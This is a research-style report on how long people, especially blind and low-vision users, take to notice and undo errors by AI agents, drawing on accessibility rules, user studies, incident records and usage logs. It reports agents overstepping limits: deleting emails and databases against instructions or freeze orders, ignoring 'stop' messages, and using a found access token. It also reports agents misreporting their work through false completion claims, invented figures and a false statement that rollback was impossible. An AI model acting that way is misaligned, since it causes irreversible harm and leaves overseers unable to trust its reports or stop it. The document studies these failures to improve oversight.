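The numbers come from "clinical experience and other guidelines", and W3C's explanation cites no particular study. W3C reasons that if a person normally has 15 seconds to press a switch, 150 seconds is enough for almost everyone, including people who have trouble with the movement. Twenty seconds should be enough for almost anyone to press any key. W3C acknowledges that "some would fail all lengths of time", which is the same limit that the never-notice probability imposes. W3C avoided longer times because they carry risks. For example, people often walk away from a payment terminal without signing off, and the next person could then use their session.

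These figures are for pressing a switch after a prompt. Finding a button among 29 others is harder, and working out what an agent did is harder still. In the example above, the slower listener took about seven times as long as the mouse user. That is within the tenfold allowance, but a longer page could easily push the ratio above ten.

The rule would require Gmail to offer a maximum of at least 50 seconds, ten times its five-second default, but its longest setting is 30 seconds. The warning option doesn't suit a five-second notice either, because the warning alone has to allow 20 seconds. Gmail already allows a 30-second delay, so it is hard to see how another 20 seconds would defeat the purpose of sending an email, though Google might argue that the limit is essential because people expect an email to leave promptly.

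W3C's examples show that the exemption leaves a lot of room for judgement. One ticket site holds seats for two minutes and is exempt, because tickets sell quickly and holding them longer might undermine the service. Another also allows two minutes but lets buyers extend the time.

W3C exempts time limits longer than 20 hours because 20 hours is longer than a full waking day. If the design firm's drive were a web service, the 24-hour bin holding the deleted folder would be exempt, although the owner was away for 60 hours. The rule protects people who need more time to use a page they have open, so it does little for someone who is away.

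### Whether a vanishing toast breaks the rule

In June 2025, accessibility specialists on a W3C mailing list disagreed about whether a toast that disappears automatically breaks WCAG 2.2.1. Livesey (2025) held that the rule is about having time to perform actions and enter information, so a toast that requires no action doesn't break it. McShane Alexandria (2025) replied that toasts almost always break it, because they often tell users what just happened or what to do next and then disappear before slower users can take them in. Cooper (2025) agreed with Livesey and could find nothing in the guidelines that forbids a message from disappearing automatically.

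W3C's explanation partly supports both sides, because it exempts some toasts and not others. It describes an email program whose toast announces new mail and vanishes after five seconds. The rule doesn't apply to that toast, because users can find the new mail in their inbox. It would apply if they had no other way to get the same information or perform the same function.

Gmail's notice confirms that a message was sent and offers Undo. W3C's test is whether the user has another way to do the same thing. By that test, the confirmation can safely disappear, because the user can check the Sent folder. But the University of Michigan tells its users that they can't recall an email once the cancellation period ends. The time limit on Undo therefore seems to fall under the rule, even though a defender of toasts could argue that the notice "requires" no action because undoing is optional.

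GitHub's *Accessible notifications and messages* advises designers not to use toasts, and lists several WCAG rules that toasts may break. On 2.2.1 it goes further than W3C, because it calls for a way to keep the message up until the user dismisses it. For a simple action such as creating an item in a list, GitHub recommends no message, because the new item is confirmation enough. For complicated results it suggests a banner that stays in place, and for tasks that take a long time it suggests an email or phone notification as well. An agent's overnight work would fit that last category.

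Obra Studio's *github no longer uses toasts* (2025) accepts that toasts are easy to miss on large screens but defends them as legitimate because people who use a business application regularly can learn where its messages appear. GitHub expects repeated exposure to teach users to ignore toasts, since so many are unimportant. Both could be true of different products. Knowing where the messages appear would help a screen reader user who jumps to the end of the page, but it wouldn't give them more time before the toast disappears.

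### Announcing, confirming and the next version

Rule 4.1.3, at level AA, requires that assistive software can present status messages without moving the user to them. A correctly built live region satisfies it. But the rule covers only whether the message is delivered, so a toast can pass even if the user can't reach its Undo button. Vispero's solution is to treat any message with a button as a dialog and move the user straight to it. The user then doesn't have to search for the button, but is interrupted each time. O'Hara would accept an undo button in a toast if the same action is available in the page itself, or if the message goes into a history that the user can open later.

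Rule 3.3.4, also at level AA, aims to prevent serious errors on pages that create legal commitments or financial transactions, change or delete data that the user controls, or submit test answers. Such a page must either check the entries and let the user correct mistakes, let the user review and confirm everything before submitting, or let the user reverse the submission. Deleting a client's drawings through a web page would be covered, but sending an ordinary email might not be. The rule sets no minimum time for reversal. A page can comply without any undo by asking for confirmation, and if an agent is operating the page, the agent may be the one confirming.

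W3C is developing a successor, WCAG 3. The working draft that W3C (2026) published on September 10 is still several years from final, and its requirements will change. W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* says WCAG 2 will stay in force for several years after the new version is complete, so 2.2.1 will remain the relevant rule for some time.

The draft lets organisations make formal assertions about their own practice, for instance that they tested transcripts with people who need them and fixed the problems they found. It recommends recording how many people took part and what disabilities they had. An organisation could make a similar assertion that blind users had tested an undo, and include the share who finished in time. That would be more informative than the number of seconds a toast stays on screen.

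### Magnifiers, braille, vibration and phones

People with low vision often enlarge part of the screen. At four times magnification, they see a quarter of its width and height, or one sixteenth of its area. A toast in a corner is outside that view most of the time. Even a perfectly built live region doesn't help users who don't also run a screen reader, and they may never know the toast appeared. Vispero gives the example of a purchase confirmation that offers a chance to cancel and disappears while the buyer is looking at a picture elsewhere on the page. Showing the toast for longer helps only if the user happens to move to that corner, so it would be better to put the message next to whatever they just clicked.

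A braille display presents text as raised dots, usually one line at a time. Someone who is typing has to move their hands to read it, so an undo notice timed for speech could disappear too soon.

Deaf users can see a toast as easily as anyone else if they are looking at the screen, but a chime won't alert them when they look away. W3C notes that people who communicate in sign language may also need more time to read text, which can be a second language for them. Vibration is one substitute for sound. *DroidRetriever* (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gathers information from phone apps. At risky or private screens, it pauses, vibrates the phone and displays a written explanation. The pause matters at least as much as the vibration, because the user may not notice a phone vibrating across the room, and the agent takes no further action while it waits.

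Android has a phone-wide setting that keeps temporary messages on screen longer. Google's *Change time to take action* lists options of 10 seconds, 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. Two minutes would be ample for everyone in the timing example, but not all apps support the setting. According to the newsletter Inclusive Android Apps, it works automatically for the system's own messages and for standard Material 3 components, but developers who build their own components have to add support. The setting also can't extend a cancellation period that an app enforces separately. Levine's instructions for changing Gmail's cancellation period require a computer, although NDTV reports that iPhone users can change it on the phone. An Android user without a computer may be left with the default five seconds.

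## Studies of blind and low-vision people using agents

A sighted person supervising an agent may see it put the wrong item in a shopping basket, but a screen reader user has to rely on the agent's own messages or go back and check the page.

Several research teams have studied blind and low-vision people working with agents, in some cases for weeks. These studies offer evidence on whether people notice an agent's errors and on how long it takes to operate a computer without seeing the screen. None of them timed how long anyone took to notice an error.

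### False reports of completion

For *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave two totally blind and two legally blind people a web agent to use for everyday tasks for a week. None had used an agent before. The agent was a modified version of TaxyAI, an open-source program that runs in Chrome. Participants made 638 requests, including 576 for tasks the agent could in principle have done. It reported completing 484 of them. Two annotators then compared the screenshots and logs with the requests.

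| What the annotators found | Tasks reported as complete |
|---|---|
| The agent did the task correctly | 189 |
| The agent made a mistake in carrying it out | 113 |
| The request left something out, and the agent used a default or left it blank | 107 |
| Several options fitted the request, and the agent picked one | 75 |

The annotators judged 61% of the reports false. Their standard is strict, because someone who asks for the cheapest sparkling water may not mind which of several equally cheap flavours arrives. Counting only the 113 mistakes in execution lowers the figure to 23%. In one of these mistakes, the agent put the "cheapest" item in the basket without sorting the products by price.

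Participants could check the agent's work by reading a numbered history of its steps, but the history did not reliably show whether the steps had worked. Some failed tasks looked complete. Participants asked for sounds or short messages while the agent was working, and for explicit confirmation at the end.

In interviews, users said they had been unaware of the other valid options in 95% of ambiguous cases. Peng and colleagues don't say how many cases this covers. If the figure held more widely, q would be about 0.95 for choices of this kind, so users could correct at most one in twenty.

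Screen readers don't announce some mistakes that a sighted person would easily see. Operator, a web agent from OpenAI, reported that it had changed a slide's background to purple when it had made it light blue, and a blind user would have had no reason to question the report.

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied eight blind people for three weeks as they used OLLA, a program the researchers built to let screen reader users give an agent written commands and follow its progress by ear. Participants installed it on their own computers and gave 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, including Word and Excel. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands, partly completed 34.3% and failed at the rest. Newer models have come out since GPT-5's release in August 2025, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now.

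Of the 431 partly completed commands, 76 involved a termination failure, meaning that the agent stopped too early, carried on without achieving anything, or kept repeating an action. In one case, it added a sheet to an Excel workbook, failed to recognise that it had finished, and kept adding sheets. OLLA gave audio feedback whenever the model judged a task complete, so an early stop would have sounded like success.

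The agent sometimes omitted the last step, for example choosing to save a document as a PDF but never pressing Save. In 89 of the partly completed commands, it did not follow part of the instruction, such as when it changed a font to Arial but ignored the requested size, or put a page number on the right instead of in the centre. A sighted user could spot the page number at a glance, but a screen reader user would generally have to ask for the alignment.

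Kodandaram and colleagues describe an agent that falsely reported failure, announcing that Word had no option for custom margins. Such a report leaves nothing to undo, but a user who believes it may give up on a feature that exists. They did not count false reports of success.

Annotators judged the outcomes, but participants could also fill in a short survey after each attempt about how it had turned out. Comparing the survey answers with the annotators' labels would show how many of the 597 unsuccessful commands participants had recognised as unsuccessful, which is close to a direct measurement of q.

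### Stopping before a choice

After their field study, Peng and colleagues built an agent called Morae that tries to pause before making a choice the user would want to make. The user then doesn't have to discover the choice afterwards. At each step, Morae does the following:

1. It identifies critical actions, which apply a condition the user has set or reveal details needed for a decision, and carries these out first.
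2. It generates questions about possible ambiguities, such as whether several items fit the request or a date is missing. It answers each with yes, no, "unanswerable" or "not important". A single yes makes the step ambiguous.
3. If the step is ambiguous, it checks whether it has collected enough detail for an informed choice. It pauses if it has and gathers more if it hasn't. If the step isn't ambiguous, it carries on.

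Morae sorts the sparkling water by price, finds a tie for the lowest price, collects the flavours and ratings, and only then pauses to present the options in a form that a screen reader can navigate. Pausing immediately would be premature, because the agent has to sort the products before it can detect a tie.

Peng and colleagues tested this on 128 tasks that called for a pause and 128 that didn't.

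| | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Needed pauses that the agent made | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| Pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Success when a pause was needed | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success when no pause was needed | 44.8% | 55.5% |

Morae missed about three in ten of the needed pauses. If users failed to notice 95% of the choices it made for them in those cases, they would still miss about 29% of ambiguous choices. Four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early. It did worse than Operator on tasks that needed no pause, and its overall success rate was only two percentage points higher than Operator's.

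While it works, Morae gives feedback in sounds rather than speech. It clicks when it presses a button, makes a typing noise when it enters text, and plays one tone when it needs an answer and another when an action succeeds. The success tone can be wrong if the agent misjudges its own work, so users can ask a second AI model to check the result visually, but they have to think to ask.

Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and the original TaxyAI on a shopping site, a calendar and a word processor.

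| Average | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Time per task | 129 s | 87 s | 56 s |
| Awareness of results, rated out of 7 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

Morae was the slowest agent but gave people the most control, and they spent much of the extra time making choices. Operator ran in a remote browser and displayed it as a stream of images, which a screen reader can't read. The awareness ratings measure how well informed people felt, and in the Magentic-UI study greater confidence didn't mean that people caught more errors.

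*Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) offers a way to test agents for this kind of restraint. In 43 of its 225 tasks, the agent must stop for approval, for instance after filling in a payment but before pressing the final button. It must also explain every step, without claiming a change that the page doesn't yet show. The best of three Gemini models passed 11 of 25 tasks.

No blind people took part in the test. The published scores don't separate out the tasks that required approval, so they don't show how often an agent would have sent money without asking. Each task also accepts only one route to the goal, so some agents may have been marked as failing when they did nothing wrong. But a test like this could catch false reports of completion before a blind user has to detect them.

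### Following an agent by ear

In *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can edit files and run commands by itself. Thirteen were totally blind and three had low vision. They spent about an hour on a set task and then used Copilot in their own work for two weeks. In the set task, they spent an average of 11.7 minutes reviewing Copilot's output, longer than on any other activity.

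Copilot announced "Working" and "Progress" while it was busy. When it needed permission to run a command, it announced that action was required, but then went back to "Progress", so participants couldn't tell that it was waiting for them. One said that if she missed an announcement, she didn't know what had happened. Another remark, "You are my accessibility feature," came from a participant after the interviewer had been telling participants what was going on.

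The interviewer also pointed out errors. One participant read in the chat panel that a run had succeeded, while the terminal, a separate panel for commands, showed an error message. He noticed it only after the interviewer pointed it out. Another asked Copilot to complete a whole report and didn't realize it had done only the first part until he was told. Two wanted to put their results into a report, but Copilot inserted invented figures instead. After a reminder, they spent a long time switching between panels to work out what was wrong. Without the interviewer, some of these errors might have gone unnoticed for days or forever, so the session times don't show how long participants would take to detect errors on their own.

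More announcements would help some users and hinder others. One participant liked a continuous sound because he could do other work and return when it stopped. Another tried to ignore the sounds because they broke his concentration. A third was listening to Copilot's answer when "progress" interrupted it, and had to go back and hear the sentence again.

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a keyboard shortcut that users can press at any time to find out what the assistant is doing and whether it needs anything from them. They also suggest a mode in which the assistant interrupts only when it needs a response.

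A related tool, AskEase, already describes the current window and the user's position in it when they press a key. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Struggle to Success*, found that 12 screen reader users completed more of the unfamiliar tasks with AskEase than with their usual sources of help. AskEase guides people through a program without acting for them, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work for supervising an agent. A status shortcut would let an overseer recover a missed announcement, but they would have no reason to press it if they thought nothing was wrong.

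Even people who found an error could have trouble reversing it. Copilot had an undo button, but the tutorial hadn't covered it and many participants didn't know it existed. The button was next to the user's own message, and one participant said he rarely went back to those. He instead asked Copilot in words to undo the change, and this seemed to work. A typed request could spare a screen reader user a long search for the button, such as the 29 Tab presses in the toast example. The user would still need to check the result, because the agent reporting the fix would be the one that made the mistake.

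### How long ordinary tasks take

The most detailed timings come from people working without an agent. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people doing the same 60 tasks on Windows computers.

| Average per task | Sighted | Blind or low-vision |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 92 s | 211 s |
| Mouse and keyboard actions | 73 | 179 |
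| Actions per second | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Success rate | 99% | 85% |

The blind and low-vision participants worked at least as fast, but needed far more actions. About 72% of their keystrokes only moved them through the interface. They also checked more, waiting for the screen reader to finish speaking and often repeating an action to confirm its result. This slowed them down but led to fewer wrong actions.

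Restoring a deleted folder most resembles the tasks that involved files and system settings. Those tasks took sighted participants an average of 52 seconds and blind and low-vision participants 114. If the times follow a lognormal distribution with the published means and spreads, a 102-second window would be enough for 90% of sighted participants' attempts but only 59% of blind and low-vision participants' attempts. Their attempts would need a 224-second window to reach 90%. These times include only operating the computer, because the instructions told participants exactly what to do. Noticing and understanding an error would take additional time.

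When the four people in the Morae field study repeated some of their tasks, they averaged 42 seconds with the agent and 217 seconds with only a screen reader. At those speeds, an agent could fill in a form wrongly in well under a minute and leave its user with several minutes of work to correct it by hand.

Averages also hide large differences between people who use the same technology. In Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' recordings, one participant needed 701 seconds to change a profile on a shopping site, while another took 297. The slower of the two made an Excel chart in 474 seconds, while a third person needed 703. Much depended on whether people moved through the interface item by item or jumped around it with shortcuts, and the same person might do either in different programs. An estimate of how long a user needs, based only on the fact that they are blind, could easily be wrong by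 a factor of two, and a timing from one program might not help an agent in the next.

The setting may have lengthened some of these times. Participants worked on the researchers' laptops, which the blind and low-vision group accessed remotely, and two people's custom shortcuts didn't work in this setup.

The researchers also gave the tasks to AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since outperformed, completed 78% of them with a mouse and keyboard, but only 42% with the keyboard alone and a screen reader running. A magnified view reduced its success further.

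Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues describe three gaps in the agents' abilities. The perception gap is that an agent misses signals that a user would get, such as screen reader announcements or controls just outside a magnified view. The cognitive gap is that it loses track of the task, for example by stopping once it has found the file it was supposed to edit. The action gap is that it uses shortcuts poorly and fails to carry out final steps such as pressing Save.

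These gaps affect oversight because a blind person could more easily follow and take over from an agent that worked through the keyboard and screen reader. At present, such an agent would succeed much less often. The agents also lacked the blind participants' protective habit of listening for a word such as "Saved" or "Submitted" before treating a task as finished.

### Small groups and low stakes

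With four to sixteen participants, these studies can establish that a problem exists, but not how common it is. One programmer who overlooks an error in the terminal is enough to show that a success message in one panel can hide a failure in another. Showing that at least 90% of blind users can undo an action in time would take 29 participants, all of them successful, at the usual 95% confidence level. If all eight participants in a study succeeded, the true rate could still be as low as 69%.

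A large number of commands doesn't solve this. Kodandaram and colleagues give a margin of about three percentage points either way for GPT-5's success rate, calculated as if the 1,258 commands were independent. But the commands came from eight people, aged 24 to 68, who ranged from beginners to experts, and the success rate for another eight people could differ by much more than three points.

The studies also contain few errors with serious consequences. Some OLLA participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying certain kinds of task after repeated failures. One wanted the agent to ask before clicking anything important. In the Morae field study, the researchers instructed the agent to ask for confirmation before purchases, deletions and other actions with outside effects. People may well check a bank transfer more carefully than a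 font, so the rates of missed errors in these studies may not apply to actions that are hard to undo.

Caution can also slow blind users down, because those who can't verify an agent's work may have to do their most sensitive tasks by hand with a screen reader. Among the programmers, 12 of the 15 who returned for the follow-up often used a mode in which Copilot changed files only with their confirmation. Ten often used the mode that let Copilot act on its own, so many used both. One participant who rarely let Copilot edit files directly said he was never sure he had checked everything.

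Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues built a recorder that logs keystrokes, window changes and the computer's audio on a single timeline, so it could help measure how long people take to notice an agent's error.

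## Incident records and usage logs

Public records of AI incidents cover the kind of serious loss that was rare in the studies of blind and low-vision users, and usage logs cover far more people than any experiment. Neither source was designed to measure correction time, but a few incident records contain enough timestamps to show how the time was spent.

### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues began with two public lists, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which held 3,754 records between them in June 2026. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for "agent" or "bot" in the titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked these against news reports and dropped 255 in which the system wasn't an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure didn't arise between the agent and the people using or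 encountering it.

Two of the researchers wrote short descriptions of what broke down in 200 randomly chosen incidents, then grouped the descriptions into failure modes. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, they had 12 modes, and one incident could fall under several. They also sorted the incidents by autonomy. In 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent continued on its own between points of human involvement. Because the definition of an agent includes chatbots, many low-autonomy incidents concern false statements and involve no action to reverse.

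Four of the modes correspond to steps in correction time.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error affected later actions or other people before anyone noticed it | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent, or to hand over to a person, failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
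| The people affected could not undo the action or get it put right | 42 | 22 | 20 |

A lack of time to intervene appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the low-autonomy ones. Part of that gap follows from how autonomy is defined, since a person who takes part in every contribution usually gets a chance to object.

Somebody eventually noticed each of the 152 undetected failures, or there would be no record of it. In one case, the agent of Lovable, a service that builds apps, wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw before anyone found it. In another, an academic outside the consultancy Deloitte found invented references in a report that the firm had already delivered to the Australian government. These are cases of long detection latency. They don't count toward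 the never-notice probability, q, which covers only errors that nobody ever notices and that therefore can't appear in any list.

### Why the counts are not rates

Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about how common each failure is. Nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out over the decade that the incidents span, so they can't calculate a rate. Whether an incident reaches a list also depends on how it ended. Suppose agents wrongly delete 1,000 folders, and the owners restore 900 and lose 100. If journalists report one in 20 of the losses and one in 900 of the recoveries, the list will contain five losses and one recovery. A reader would conclude that 83% of these deletions are permanent, when the real figure is 10%.

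The lists don't even contain all the incidents that became public. In a sample of records with "agent" in the title, one list had 20 incidents and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. If each list had drawn independently from the same pool of publicised incidents, that overlap would imply a pool of about 50, of which the two lists together held 30. The real pool is probably larger, because both lists depend on the press and so are more likely to pick up the same stories. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the records the search had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents, which suggests that it missed around 230 altogether. All 23 fit the existing failure modes, so the set of failure modes seems more complete than the incident counts.

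Neither list has a field for how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm, or for whether anyone could undo the result. To find out how long a correction took, a reader has to go back to what the people involved posted at the time.

### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through a chat app. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. Yue said that the size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens its record of a conversation to make room, and that her instruction to wait was lost.

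She could see the agent's commands directly in the chat on her phone. Willison (2026) gives the times of her messages from a screenshot she published. At 6:00 PM she asked what was going on. At 6:01 she told the agent not to do it, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. Her later messages to the agent, which appear in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, confirm that it stopped only when she ended all its processes there.

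The chat shows times only to the minute, so between two and four minutes passed from her first message to her last. The screenshot doesn't show when the first deletion happened or when she reached the computer, so we don't know how long she took to notice the deletions or how long the whole incident lasted. She went from asking a question to objecting in about a minute. All the remaining delay came from having to reach a control that worked, because the chat she used to instruct the agent could not stop it. Someone who was away from home or unable to run would have taken much longer.

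Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that the agent attempted to delete emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, reports hundreds of deleted emails and data loss. IBTimes UK reports that thousands of messages vanished, while Wang and colleagues describe more than 200 emails as "irreversibly deleted".

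The most direct evidence is the agent's own command in the screenshot, which carries a note to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Gmail normally keeps messages in its trash for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored them, and "irreversibly" is probably wrong. But the note doesn't prove what the command did, and another note in the same screenshot refers to nuking the older mail. None of these accounts quotes Yue on whether she got the emails back.

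If the emails were in the trash, the 30-day bin protected her from permanent loss, and her run to the computer only limited how many she had to restore. With a short undo window, the run would have mattered far more. If an agent deletes emails at a steady pace for four minutes and each deletion can be undone for only 30 seconds, seven eighths of the deleted emails are unrecoverable by the time it stops.

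Yue called it a rookie mistake. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and she had become overconfident. This fits the coding experiment, where a run of correct work may have made people less careful, but here the error was obvious once it began.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and also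 removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

Even someone watching the screen would have struggled to read that command, recognise the wrong volume and intervene within nine seconds. Participants in the robot experiment took about five seconds to say "stop" when the robot went for the wrong object, and they were expecting mistakes. The only realistic safeguards were approval before the deletion or a way to undo it afterwards. Crane now wants approval by text message, email or some other method that an agent can't complete by itself.

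Crane doesn't mention what alerted him to the deletion, but within ten minutes he had used the social network X to contact Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and one of Cooper's colleagues. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. In the meantime he restored a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday he helped rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers were arriving to collect their cars.

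*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that Cooper confirmed restoring the data took 30 minutes once the two men had connected. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) shows Crane's post with Monday's date, probably because of a time difference. The correction therefore took about two days, including at most ten minutes to notice the problem and about half an hour to restore the data. Nearly all the rest was spent reaching someone able and willing to restore the data.

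It isn't clear why that took so long. Crane's first post quotes Cooper's reply that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but Crane later credited Cooper with stepping in as soon as he found out. Cooper may have seen the first message without realising how serious the loss was.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that a volume deleted through the website's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the same deletion sent by software took effect immediately. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer had configured any. But the agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the dashboard, so an overseer who checked there would have concluded that nothing was left to restore.

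Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked on the company's support forum for any copy of the data, including an internal backup. An employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, which also emails the customer a restoration link. The thread later closed automatically with the status "Solved". There may have been no disaster backup of that volume. But Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views and put him in contact with the chief executive, which suggests that whether a loss is permanent can depend on whom the owner reaches.

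In Waghmare and Sufi's classification, the command looked irreversible (R4) but turned out to be hard to recover from (R3), because undoing it required people at another company. Railway has since given deletions by software the same 48-hour window. That would have given Crane, who noticed within ten minutes, ample time, but the owner of the design firm, who was away for 60 hours, would still have lost the folder.

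Even a full restoration doesn't reverse everything. The rental companies had spent a Saturday working without their records. They had also taken two more days of bookings that were not in Friday's database, so somebody presumably had to combine the two. Incident lists, however, can overstate the lasting damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss", and Wang and colleagues describe the deletion without mentioning the recovery.

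### Replit and the undo that supposedly didn't exist

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

Lemkin apparently discovered the deletion when he came back to the project. In a post that appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he wondered whether the agent had deleted his database "between my last session and now". No source gives the time of the deletion, so his detection latency is unknown.

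When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases. He tried the rollback, and it worked. Fortune describes him as recovering the data manually, which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. LatestLY dates his posts about the deletion and the successful rollback to July 18, while The Register dates the second to July 19, so the correction came within about a day of his first post.

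He could have checked the agent's claim against Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes as listing database changes among the things a rollback reverses. But the same passage described rollback as affecting the development environment, and the lost database was the live one. Replit began separating the two automatically only after the incident, so even a careful reader might have been unsure whether a rollback would restore the data. A rollback also discards everything done since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits, which is another reason to hesitate. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the service had backups and could restore them with one click, according to NDTV.

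Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said the database was gone. Some people in his position would have given up, and a longer recovery window would not have helped them. The PocketOS agent made a similar mistake when it described its deletion as irreversible. After an error, an agent's account of what is recoverable is weak evidence, so the product would do better to show the overseer the available backups directly.

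The AI Incident Database's title for the case describes it as "Leading to Loss of Production Data", but The Register's article, which the database reproduces, reports that the rollback worked.

### Where the time went

| Step | OpenClaw | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Commands appeared in the chat | Unknown | Apparently on returning to the project |
| Noticing | By 6:00 PM | Within 10 minutes | Unknown |
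| Understanding | About a minute after the first question | Unclear for over 30 hours whether the data still existed | Hampered by the agent's false answer |
| Deciding | By 6:01 PM | Within 10 minutes | Tried the rollback despite that answer |
| Reaching the control | Three failed messages, then a run | About two days | Available all along |
| Undo takes effect | Unknown whether she restored the emails | About 30 minutes | Within about a day of his first post |

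In the two cases from 2026, the owners noticed within minutes and then lost time at the control. These cases aren't good evidence that noticing is usually quick, because they became news when the owners saw what had happened and wrote about it, and a company whose live database disappears finds out almost immediately. In another incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a user asked Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to tidy a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone.

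All three people also worked in technology and had unusual access to help. Yue knew which processes to end, and Crane and Lemkin could get a chief executive's attention in public. An ordinary customer with the same problem, such as the owner of a small design firm, might wait days in a support queue.

### What Anthropic's logs contain

Usage logs don't depend on publicity, because they also include sessions in which nothing newsworthy happened. The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions and of its business customers' tool calls. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the customers' records, so the company checked Claude's classifications against internal data where it could.

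| Measure | Figure | Source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a run | About 45 seconds | Claude Code |
| Length that one run in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025, over 45 minutes by January 2026 | Claude Code |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for newer users, over 40% at 750 sessions | Claude Code |
| Runs that the user interrupts | 5% at around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users | Claude Code |
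| Tool calls with a person apparently involved | 73% | Business customers |
| Tool calls with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% | Business customers |
| Tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% | Business customers |

A short hold becomes less useful as runs get longer. Suppose an agent sends an email at a random moment in a 45-second run, the program holds it for 30 seconds, and the user looks only when the run ends. There is a two-thirds chance that the agent sent the email in the last 30 seconds, which leaves the user some time to cancel. If the user needs 20 seconds to read the email and find the button, the chance of cancelling in time falls to 22%. In a 45-minute run, it is below 0.5%.

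The low share of irreversible actions is less reassuring for long runs. If every tool call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of ten calls would have about an 8% chance of including at least one irreversible action, and a run of 100 about a 55% chance. Real runs will differ because irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work. An agent that answers customers' emails takes one with every reply, while an agent that edits a program may take none. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as those that repeatedly edit files. Some calls that Claude classed as irreversible may have been tests with no real effect.

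The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell as the work got harder, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical in long runs, so people supervise less closely where an early mistake can affect the most later work.

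### What an interruption means

People interrupt an agent for many reasons besides correcting it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had what they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about the task (5%).

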